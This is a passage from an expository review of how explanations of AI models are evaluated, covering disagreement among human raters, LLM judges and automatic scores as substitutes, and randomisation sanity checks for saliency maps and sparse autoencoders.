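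Grok 4.1 Fast matched the human ratings most closely, with an alpha of 0.446 and a tau of 0.409. This alpha is much higher than the alpha among people. If the model was compared with average human ratings, that would explain the difference, since averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. People disagreed with each other more than the models did throughout. Even for explanations that the models had rated consistently, alpha among people was only 0.079, so the disagreement was not simply due to a choice of confusing examples.

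People and models also differed in how they rated the statement that an explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation. People's ratings of this statement rose and fell with their ratings of the other five, while the models' ratings of it were largely independent of their other ratings. Perhaps people formed one overall impression and applied it to all six statements.

Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using models with at least 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to pick out a few promising explanations, and then testing those on people. They also want someone to check the facts, since neither the models nor the people did so reliably. When the researchers allowed a little randomness in the models' answers and repeated each question five times, eight of the 14 models gave identical ratings in fewer than half of the cases. The researchers did not ask the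 human participants the same question twice, so the study cannot show how much of their disagreement came from lasting differences in taste.

### Choices between explanations of an app

When people have to choose between explanations, it doesn't matter how generously or harshly they rate, but they may still disagree. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) took 58 reviews by users who were confused by something in the Spotify app. For each review, ChatGPT wrote one explanation and a team of four engineers wrote another. Fourteen people, recruited from the researchers' social networks, friends and family, chose between the two without knowing who had written which.

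The 14 participants chose the engineers' explanation 447 times and ChatGPT's 365 times. All 14 agreed on only three reviews, and 31 reviews had no clear majority. Kappa was 0.16, which means that two people agreed about 58% of the time, compared with the roughly 50.5% expected by chance given the overall split of the votes.

Eight other engineers chose between pairs of requirements, which are instructions to developers about what the app must explain. Their kappa was 0.49, equivalent to agreeing on about 76% of reviews. They agreed more than the ordinary users did, but the two groups judged different texts, so the difference may not be due to expertise. Requirements must also meet professional standards, whereas an explanation only has to suit its reader. The users often gave correctness as a reason for their choice, although they had no special knowledge of how Spotify works. Some of their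 disagreement may therefore have been about facts they could not check.

### Stable averages and divided groups

An average can be fairly stable even when individuals hardly agree. Suppose that 10% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between explanations that affect everyone's ratings in the same way, and 90% comes from individual taste, mood and misreading. A single person's rating then has a reliability of 0.1, which is roughly what an alpha of 0.1 means. If 17 people's ratings are averaged, the shared part stays at 10, but the individual part shrinks to 90/17, or about 5.3, because individual differences partly cancel out. The shared part is then 10/15.3, or about 65%, of the variation in the averages.

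The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of people, k, and any single-rater reliability, r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 17 and r = 0.1, this is 1.7/2.6, or 0.65. If another 17 people of the same kind rated the same explanations, their averages should correlate at about 0.65 with the original group's. For the alphas Wardatzky and colleagues found, the result ranges from 0.43 to 0.68. Reaching 0.8 with r = 0.1 would take 36 people. Averages for whole kinds of explanation are even more stable, since each human average in the table above combines ratings from more than 40 people.

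The average of 17 people's ratings is much less useful for predicting one new person's ratings, with a correlation of only about 0.26 in this example. Even the average of a million people would have a correlation of 0.32, leaving 90% of the variation in the new person's ratings unexplained. The part of the ratings that people share is not necessarily good judgement. If everyone rates longer explanations higher, that shared preference raises the calculated reliability.

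An average can also hide a division. Suppose that explanation A lists the reasons for a loan refusal and explanation B describes what would have led to approval. Half the applicants choose A nine times in ten, and the other half choose B nine times in ten. The pooled share for A is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The Bradley–Terry model would give A and B equal scores, which might mislead a researcher into thinking it doesn't matter which one the lender sends. If the lender sends everyone A, half the applicants will nearly always get the explanation they like less. If it sends each half their usual favourite, applicants will get the explanation they prefer 90% of the time instead of 50%.

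Kappa would not reveal the division. Two people from the same half agree 82% of the time and two from different halves agree 18% of the time, so agreement averages 50%, the same as for people who toss a coin. To tell a divided group from an indifferent one, the researcher has to ask each person several similar questions. A person's answers to two such questions match 82% of the time in the divided group, compared with half the time in a group of coin-tossers.

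### Context, expertise and culture

Some disagreement comes from the kind of decision being explained. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 698 people in the United States to one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a warning of heart disease, a delayed car journey and a film recommendation. Participants ranked six explanations. One gave every cause of the decision and another was a counterfactual. The others compared the user with someone who got the opposite result, with the user's own earlier situation, or with people who got the same result.

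Participants preferred the complete list of causes overall, but for the refused loan they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with someone who got the opposite result. For the delayed journey, a comparison with the user's usual trip ranked about as high as the complete list. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, these differences are good evidence that context affects preferences. However, participants only ranked the explanations and did not use them. The preference after a loan refusal may also depend on the study's design, since Ramon and colleagues found no significant preference among formats in that situation.

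People in the same scenario also wanted different things. In their written comments, 14 participants disliked being compared with other people, while 17 liked comparisons with typical or similar people.

Thinking style mattered much less. Ahn and colleagues asked participants how they usually make decisions, for instance by reasoning carefully or putting decisions off, and estimated how these habits related to their preferences. People who tended to avoid decisions felt slightly less able to make sense of the information (standardised coefficient −0.11). Those who felt less able to do so were slightly more likely to find one of the comparisons useful (coefficient −0.1). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.01, which is far too small for a designer to choose someone's explanation based on a questionnaire about decision-making.

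Expertise has clearer effects, though studies of real experts are often tiny. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations from a system that reasons about events such as illegal fishing, using 123 crowdworkers and five industry experts. People generally preferred the more complex explanations once the system had removed the low-level steps of logic. The experts did not need the explanations to include background knowledge they already had, such as facts about the region. This is plausible, but a sample of five is too small to show how much experts vary.

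*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 231 people each received one of four descriptions of a simulated self-driving car's rules: a decision tree, a computer program, a plain text or a text simplified for easier reading. Participants watched short videos and predicted the car's next moves before and after they saw the description. Overall, they predicted better with the tree but considered the simplified text more useful. People who knew little computer science did relatively well with the simplified text. As experience increased, the texts did worse relative to the tree and the program in the prediction test, and relative to the program in the ratings. A researcher who tested these formats only on colleagues would probably underestimate how useful text is to everyone else.

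Participants who had first seen the car crash had a worse attitude to the explanations than those who had seen it finish safely, but they predicted the car's behaviour no less well. Their ratings of the explanations partly reflected their opinion of the car.

Groups can also agree for different reasons. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) showed people with and without a background in AI three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another described them without giving reasons, and the third displayed, without context, the numbers behind its choices, which were the program's estimates of how useful each action would be.

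In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) found that people with and without an AI background both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, and that those with an AI background were more inclined to do so. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they could not fully understand them. People without one took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent. A researcher who recruited both groups and saw them agree would have had a result that looked robust, even though neither group had a good reason for its confidence.

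Culture is harder to assess because few studies compare countries. Peters and Carman's *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. It also cites psychological research showing that people in individualist and collectivist societies often explain behaviour differently. The studies here have similar limits. Ahn and colleagues recruited only in the United States, and Wardatzky and colleagues required fluent English. People elsewhere might respond quite differently to a comparison with another person, but these samples could not show this.

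### Strong preferences against the majority

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability Preferences*, looked at individuals as well as averages. Seventeen people directed a self-driving car through a virtual city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a heatmap of the scene. After the first practice task, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that an irrelevant reason, such as turning left because it was nearly noon, indicated a mistake. The researchers counted how often participants followed wrong suggestions.

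On average, participants preferred sentences to heatmaps and heatmaps to trees. They also followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with heatmaps. But 20% preferred trees to heatmaps, some of them strongly. More than a quarter did at least as well with a tree or a heatmap as with sentences. Several people made the most mistakes with their favourite format.

Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that personalisation is crucial, but their evidence that people prefer different formats is stronger than their evidence that people do better with different formats. Each person ranked the formats on several questions, such as which was their favourite and which was easiest to use, so a consistent ranking probably reflects a real preference. But each person completed only about three of the main tasks with each format. With so few tasks, some people would do best with an unusual format by luck.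 Repeating the tasks on another day would show whether the same people did well with the same format. The researchers also didn't test whether giving people a personalised format would reduce their mistakes.

### Recruitment, subgroups and held-out people

The most direct remedy is to recruit the people who will use the explanations. For letters about refused loans, this means applicants rather than engineers or students. Researchers then don't have to guess whether one group's answers apply to another, but when the users are specialists, they are hard to find. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if each expert has a reliability of 0.1, the average of five experts has a reliability of only 0.36. Each expert would need a reliability of about 0.27 for the average of five to be as stable as that of 17 crowdworkers. Even the right people may disagree with each other, and applicants may be as divided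 as the two halves in the example above.

Researchers can report results for subgroups, preferably ones they chose before seeing the data. This would reveal a split between, say, programmers and everyone else. But smaller groups produce less stable averages. If 17 people, each with a reliability of 0.1, are divided into groups of nine and eight, the reliability of each group's average falls to about 0.5, unless people within a group agree more than people in general. Differences in judgement may also not follow any obvious characteristic. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and education affect people's preferences and trust, but describes knowledge of such links as limited. Researchers can also publish the full distribution of votes, as Obaidi and colleagues did, so that readers can tell a result of 7 to 7 from one of 14 to 0.

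A researcher who has turned people's answers into a score should test it on people whose answers did not help to create it, as Bibal and Frénay did with their maps of data. Holding back some answers from each person is a weaker test, because the score may fit only the habits of those particular people. Testing on new people shows whether the score works for others from the same population, but not whether it works for populations the researcher did not sample.

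Low agreement also limits how often any such score can match people's choices. If two people choose the same explanation only 58% of the time, as in the Spotify study, a score can match at most about 70% of individual choices unless it gives different answers for different people.

### Adapting explanations to the listener

Personalisation accounts most fully for differences between people, but it requires information about each person or group. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from choices between pairs of explanations. The method was applied to image classifiers, including one that identifies birds in photographs. Each explanation of the bird classifier listed six claims, such as "yellow belly: yes", from a vocabulary of 312.

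The method trains two further programs. A speaker writes the claims, and a listener tries to work out the classifier's answer from the claims without seeing the photograph. For each photograph, the speaker produces four candidate explanations, which the method ranks by

fidelity + 0.2 × probability that the listener identifies the answer

Fidelity is the share of claims that are true of the bird, with correct negative claims counting for 0.4 instead of 1. Suppose two explanations contain only true positive claims, but the listener would have a 6% chance of identifying the bird from the vaguer one and an 80% chance from the other. Their totals are 1.012 and 1.16, so the more informative one scores higher. Accuracy has more influence than usefulness, but the method doesn't rule out false claims. Replacing one of six true claims with a false one lowers the total by 0.167, which the explanation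 could recover if the false claim raised the listener's chance of identifying the bird by more than 83 percentage points.

Four ranked candidates provide six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected explanation. The speaker learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to train chatbots. This method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but an explanation's score depends on how much more likely the new speaker is to produce it than the old one was. Suppose the new speaker is twice as likely as the old one to produce the preferred explanation and half as likely to produce the rejected one. With the researchers' setting of 0.6, the difference in scores is 0.6 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.83, which gives the preferred explanation a 70% chance of being chosen over the rejected one. Training raises this probability without changing the speaker too abruptly. The listener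 then trains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats.

Teneggi and colleagues simulated people's choices, although the method could use real ones. One simulated listener preferred claims about a bird's head, colours and patterns, and became less certain of its answer when an explanation covered other features, such as the bill. The speaker learned to avoid those other features. With chest X-rays, it learned to use medical terms for a simulated doctor and everyday words for a simulated patient.

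The researchers then tested the bird explanations on 40 people. Participants studied five species, labelled A to E to hide their names, and identified birds from lists of claims alone. They did better overall with the speaker adapted to heads, colours and patterns than with the unadapted one. The results for three of the species, with the accuracy of the simulated listeners for comparison, were less straightforward:

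| Species | Simulated listener, unadapted | Simulated listener, adapted | People, unadapted | People, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 100% | 96% | 52% | 79% |
| Black and white warbler | 100% | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Wilson's warbler | 83% | 96% | 60% | 36% |

The adapted explanation of the goldfinch mentioned its black wings and black forehead, which helped people tell it from Wilson's warbler, another yellow bird. The useful clues for Wilson's warbler were about its bill, but the adapted speaker had learned to leave these out. Each human percentage comes from only about 32 answers, so the exact differences are uncertain.

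Everyone received the same adapted explanations, so the experiment did not test personalisation. Rosenberger and colleagues tested personalisation with their models of bicycle demand and found no benefit. Teneggi and colleagues' method also rewarded claims for being true of the bird, but not for naming the features the classifier had used. A participant could identify a goldfinch from its black forehead even if the classifier had relied on something else in the photograph.

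For all three species, adapting the explanations changed people's accuracy in the opposite direction from the simulated listener's. A designer relying on the simulation would have expected the adapted explanations to help with Wilson's warbler, but they lowered people's accuracy most for that species. Teneggi and colleagues cite this result as a reason to collect preferences from real people.

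## Language models and automatic scores as substitutes for human judges

Teneggi and colleagues' simulated listener poorly predicted which bird explanations would help people. Researchers still have good reason to want a substitute for human judges, because asking people is slow and expensive, and a program that searches through thousands of explanations would need a judgment of each one.

One substitute is an automatic score, which a computer calculates from the explanation. A researcher can create one by training a program to predict people's ratings, or by devising a formula and checking it against ratings. Another is an LLM judge, a large language model that receives the same materials as a participant and answers the same questions.

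These methods need different amounts and kinds of human data. Training a scorer takes thousands of ratings across a wide range of explanations, with some held back for testing. A formula needs ratings only to check its scores against people's judgments, so a small study may be enough. An LLM judge can answer without any ratings, but the researcher needs the original questions and materials to prompt it, and people's answers to check it. Published averages are enough to check the LLM's average ratings, but the researcher needs each participant's answers to check whether it reproduces people's disagreements.

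### Scores trained on ratings or checked against them

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of explanations for image classifiers and used them to train a scorer. The whole system, which they call PASTA, covers 1,000 photographs and 20 explanation methods. Some methods produce heatmaps, and others list concepts, such as "wheel" or "headlight", that counted towards the classifier's answer.

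Five people rated each explanation on six questions, using a five-point scale. The first four questions asked whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the answer, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. The last two asked how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the photograph. The paper reports 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, but also says that each annotator's task was to rate 147 explanations, which would produce only about 21,000 ratings. It is therefore unclear how many ratings each person gave.

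The annotators were 17 women and seven men, aged 19 to 37, all living in India. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared individual ratings with the most common rating for each explanation. Agreement was similar for men and women and across age groups, though slightly lower among the older annotators. This is weak evidence that other people would give similar ratings, since nobody was over 37 or lived outside India. The annotators also had training in explanation methods and weekly meetings to clear up confusion, which may have made them agree more than untrained people would.

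To score a new explanation, PASTA uses an existing model for pictures and text to turn it into a list of numbers. A small neural network then predicts the most common of the five human ratings from these numbers and the classifier's answer. The researchers tested the scorer on photographs and explanation methods not used in its training. The table shows how well one version of the scorer and a single annotator each agreed with the most common rating. The measure is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

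| Question | Scorer | Single annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the answer? | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can it be trusted? | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.75 |

The comparison probably favors the annotators, because each annotator's own rating helped determine the most common rating. Even so, the scorer did much worse than they did, especially on ease of understanding, the question closest to interpretability.

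The scorer might still be good enough to rank whole methods, since errors on individual explanations partly cancel out. The researchers compared its scores for three heatmap methods with an earlier benchmark and described the rankings as consistent. Both put the same method last, but the scorer rated GradCAM slightly above RISE (3.15 to 3.11), while the earlier benchmark had RISE clearly ahead.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, used a formula instead. FaCT is an image classifier that bases its answers on concepts it has learned itself, such as wheels or the colour yellow. The concepts have no names, so people must work out what each one stands for from photographs with the relevant pixels highlighted. The paper's concept-consistency score, or C²-score, measures how alike the highlighted areas are.

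A separate vision model converts each highlighted area into a list of numbers. The formula averages the similarity between these lists over pairs of photographs, giving more weight to photographs in which the concept is strongly present. It then subtracts the similarity that random highlighting would produce. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of an ordinary network of the same type.

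Thirty-eight volunteers rated samples of FaCT's concepts and of the channels on a five-point scale, and found the concepts much more interpretable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that the C²-score correlates with users' ratings. This is encouraging because the formula was not derived from anyone's ratings. But it captures only one reason a concept might be easy to recognise. A concept such as "things people sit on" could score badly because its examples look different, even if most people would recognise it at once.

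### Language models as participants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated a published experiment with seven language models in place of people. In the original, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne, an app judged either whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The app gave causal or counterfactual explanations for its decisions. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's decisions in new cases and said how confident they were.

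Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared nine statistical results, such as whether the type of explanation affected helpfulness ratings. The best two models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched people on six of the nine. All seven models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. Six matches out of nine is weak evidence of agreement, because if each match were a coin toss, a model would get six or more about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven models would usually do so. The real odds depend on how likely each result was to be matched by chance. The researchers acknowledge that the models may also have seen the original study in their training data.

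They ran each model repeatedly and analysed the answers in two ways, either averaging the runs or treating each run as a separate participant. Averaging brought the results closer to people's in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. The variation between runs therefore seems to have been mostly noise, unlike the differences between real participants.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The task was to identify the species of an iris from its measurements. Some questions came with a table showing how strongly each measurement favoured one species, produced by LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour near a single input. Others came with similar flowers from the training data, or with no explanation. After each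 answer, the judge rated the explanation on five statements about qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness.

People and both models gave their worst ratings when there was no explanation. However, GPT-4o also rated the LIME tables and the similar flowers significantly differently on all five statements, while people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any. A researcher who had used only GPT-4o would have concluded that one method was better, although people rated them about equally. Having an explanation also significantly affected people's accuracy, but not GPT-4o's. Everyone received the average measurements of both species, and these may have been enough for GPT-4o to do the task without an explanation.

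More recent models have not removed these problems. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, simplicity and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). They then asked 48 people to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. Across 32 pairs of average ratings, covering four text explanations on eight qualities, the rank correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.69, but their ratings differed by an average of 0.87 points.

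The correlation is hard to interpret because it pools ratings of different qualities. Suppose people give two explanations 6.0 and 5.8 for clarity, and 3.0 and 3.4 for actionability, while the LLM gives them 5.6 and 5.9 for clarity, and 3.1 and 2.9 for actionability. The LLM ranks the two explanations in the opposite order from people on both qualities, yet the rank correlation across all four pairs of ratings is 0.6, because both the LLM and people rate the explanations higher for clarity than for actionability. In the real data, GPT-5.4 put the four explanations in the same order as people for simplicity and in almost the reverse order for actionability (a correlation of −0.89). Four explanations are too few to tell whether either result would hold for others.

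Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It rated simplicity 1.84 points higher on average as a developer than as an end user, a large effect in the expected direction. But the comparison with people averaged over all four personas, so it does not show whether real developers and end users differ by nearly as much.

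Ratings also depend on which LLM is the judge. For how understandable an explanation was overall, GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.18 with Mistral Small 4's. Claude's and Mistral's ratings were essentially uncorrelated. The researchers recommend using LLM judges to screen large numbers of explanations, followed by human studies.

### Language models as readers

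Researchers can also evaluate an explanation by how a model responds to it, without asking the model for a rating. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took a reasoning trace written by one model, removed any explicit statement of the answer and gave the trace to other models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 medical calculation problems, this raised the rate at which models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%. They also built combined traces one sentence at a time, with several models generating candidates for the next sentence and another model selecting the most probable one.

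Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated traces from four sources (two single models and two combinations). Sources whose traces more often led models to the same answer also tended to get higher ratings for clarity and ease of following. With only four sources, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24, and come close much more often.

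Shared traces made models agree more on wrong answers as well as right ones, so agreement between models didn't guarantee a correct answer. People's ratings didn't reliably indicate correctness either. People rated the steps in GPT-OSS-20B's traces significantly less clear than those in DAPO-Qwen-32B's, but Pal and colleagues found that the two sets of traces led models to correct answers about equally often, 39% and 38% of the time.

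### Matching the order, the scores and the spread

An LLM judge could succeed by putting explanations in the same average order as people do, by matching people's score for each one, or by reproducing the spread of people's opinions. Suppose ten people and two LLMs rate three explanations from 1 to 5, and each LLM answers ten times.

| Judge | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
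| People | Ten 4s | Five 5s and five 1s | Ten 2s |
| First LLM | Ten 3s | Ten 2s | Ten 1s |
| Second LLM | Ten 4s | Ten 3s | Ten 2s |

Both LLMs rank the explanations in the same order as people do on average, which is enough for a lender that only wants to know which one is best. But if the lender requires an average of at least 3.5, the first LLM's ratings lead it to reject A, which everyone liked. The second LLM gets every average right but does not show that people disagree about B. A lender relying on it would expect everyone to find B tolerable, when half the applicants would find it very poor.

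Most of the evidence for LLM judges concerns their rankings. Wardatzky and colleagues' film study found that models agreed more on the ranking than on the scores, and the errors of almost a point in *XAI-Arena* suggest that the scores are unreliable even when the overall pattern is right. PASTA's scorer is designed to ignore disagreement among annotators. If three annotators give an explanation a 2 and the other two give it a 5, the scorer is trained to predict a 2.

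Wang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied far less than people's. Their test statistic, F, rises when the gaps between conditions are large compared with the variation within each condition. For the statement about understanding, F was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o's gaps were twice as large as people's, its answers would have varied only about an eighth as much as theirs within each condition. Thirty-eight runs of one model are therefore more like one participant answering 38 times than like 38 participants. The low variation also makes the usual significance test misleading, because a tiny difference between conditions looks certain when every run gives nearly the same answer.

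Making the LLM's answers more random would increase their spread without solving the problem. If the LLM gave B a 5 or a 1 at random, its ratings would match the ten people's, but the lender could not use them to predict which applicants would dislike B. For that, the LLM's answers would have to vary with the same characteristics as real people's, and researchers would have to check this against individual people's answers.

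### Imitating people who cannot see the model

Suppose an LLM could match people in all these respects. If 80 of 100 volunteers called "Your income is too low" the clearer explanation of the loan refusal, the LLM would choose it in 80 of 100 runs. The volunteers had no way of knowing that income has no effect on the lender's decisions, so the LLM would repeat their mistake however accurately it imitated them.

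PASTA's data suggest that human ratings reveal little about faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, Kazmierczak and colleagues altered the parts of each photograph that a heatmap marked as important or unimportant and recorded how much the classifier's confidence changed. The correlation between this measure and people's ratings was never above 0.11, even for the question of whether an explanation could be trusted. The measure is imperfect, and the result depended somewhat on how the researchers altered the photographs, but none of their methods produced a strong relationship.

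This becomes a practical problem when a program tries to maximise the score. The heatmap method RISE covers random parts of a photograph and gives each version a weight equal to the classifier's confidence in its answer. The researchers changed the weight to

λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary RISE. When λ is 1, the classifier's confidence has no influence on the weights, and the program searches only for a heatmap that people would like. At that setting, the heatmaps began to highlight spurious areas and omit others. The researchers warn that such explanations neglect the model's true behaviour.

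Using the scorer to choose among existing heatmaps did no such damage. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. This use was safer because every candidate came from a method that had analyzed the classifier.

Asking an LLM directly about faithfulness doesn't solve the problem either. *XAI-Arena* had GPT-5.4 rate how closely each explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. It compared these ratings with a test that removed features in order of their supposed importance and measured the change in the model's output. The correlation was −0.13, so explanations that did better on the test received, if anything, slightly lower ratings. The ratings were much more closely related to stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), but a stable explanation can still misrepresent the model's reasoning.

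GPT-5.4 also gave higher faithfulness ratings to explanations of logistic regressions than to those of neural networks, and rated SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, more than two points above LIME. Its instructions named the model type and the explanation method, so its ratings may partly reflect the reputations of those models and methods. The same difficulty arises when an LLM sees only the text of a reasoning trace and judges which steps were important.

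The C²-score has a similar limitation because it compares highlighted areas with each other, not with the classifier's output. A method that always highlighted dogs' muzzles could score well even if the classifier ignored muzzles. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore dealt with faithfulness separately, designing FaCT so that its concepts' contributions add up exactly to the number the model computes for each answer. When they deleted concepts in order of these contributions, the output fell faster than when they ordered them by other measures of importance.

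## How a clear explanation can be unrelated to the model

An explanation can look right and still have little to do with the model. In the simplest case, the explanation would be the same whatever the model was. Suppose the lender's software highlights the income box on every refused application because that box is the largest on the form. Applicants might find this convincing, but the software would still highlight income if the lender replaced its model with a coin toss.

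### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this problem in heatmaps, which are also called saliency maps. The researcher starts with a trained network and a heatmap for one of its answers, then replaces the weights (the numbers learned in training) in the network's last layer with random ones and makes a new heatmap for the same image. The researcher then does the same to the layer before it, and so on until nothing the network learned remains. A heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal along the way.

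Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did GradCAM's heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation uses the same calculation as gradient maps but discards negative values at certain steps. Its heatmaps hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomized, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. Anyone who judged by the outline would have missed the change.

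Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. Its output looked strikingly like the Guided Backpropagation maps. That resemblance may be why such maps are convincing. If the network's answer is "bird" and the heatmap shows a neat outline of a bird, people see what they would have pointed to themselves.

A second version of the test randomises the training data instead. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The network did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had used the digit's shape to reach its answer. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these gets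 the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the explanations can't reveal anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what failing the test shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so its heatmap could resemble the trained network's because both heatmaps correctly show what their networks respond to.

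They therefore designed tasks in which the right heatmap should change with training. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the espresso's group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for networks not trained on this task, but only the espresso for the trained network. Both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient maps passed, so Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to show which method is better. Their evidence is mostly example heatmaps, so it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to the model but not how reliably it does.

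*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified two further problems with the test. First, noise scores well. A heatmap of random dots looks completely different each time, so it gets an excellent score while revealing nothing about the model. Second, randomising the last few layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. A good heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. This argument is a weaker defence of a heatmap that stays the same after every layer has been randomised.

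Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the image in the order of importance each method assigns them and measures the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradient maps on this test, although it ranked below them in the randomisation test.

Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only alongside other evidence. The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after researchers randomized the network, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. By that measure, the heatmap barely depended on the network. But only 10.9% of the most important tenth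 of the image stayed the same, close to the 10% expected by chance, so by this second measure the heatmap depended on the network almost completely.

### Features found in random networks

Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable, such as legal terminology. Because the list may contain tens of thousands of features, a language model writes the descriptions. It receives the texts that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. A language model then takes the person's place in forward simulation, using the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. The accuracy of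 these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings the trained and random models got similar interpretability scores, especially the larger ones. The scores do measure something, because they fell to about chance in a control where each word was represented by new random numbers every time it appeared. But a good score seems to require only that the same word always produces similar numbers, which is true even in a random network.

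The researchers found a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A description such as "the word 'bank'" can be accurate about a feature of a random network without revealing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't prove that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing more.

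In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Each feature has a direction, the pattern of numbers it adds when active. In one version, they kept every direction close to its random starting point. This version's average interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. The two autoencoders did about equally well (0.73 and 0.72) on a test of whether changing features could alter one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

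These figures are less damaging than they look, because the autoencoder could still learn a good deal while keeping its directions "close" to their starting points. The directions needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, and a direction that meets this limit can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to something unrelated to its starting point. The score on the fact-changing test dropped to around 0.6 when the researchers fixed the directions completely. When they instead fixed the random patterns that determine which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

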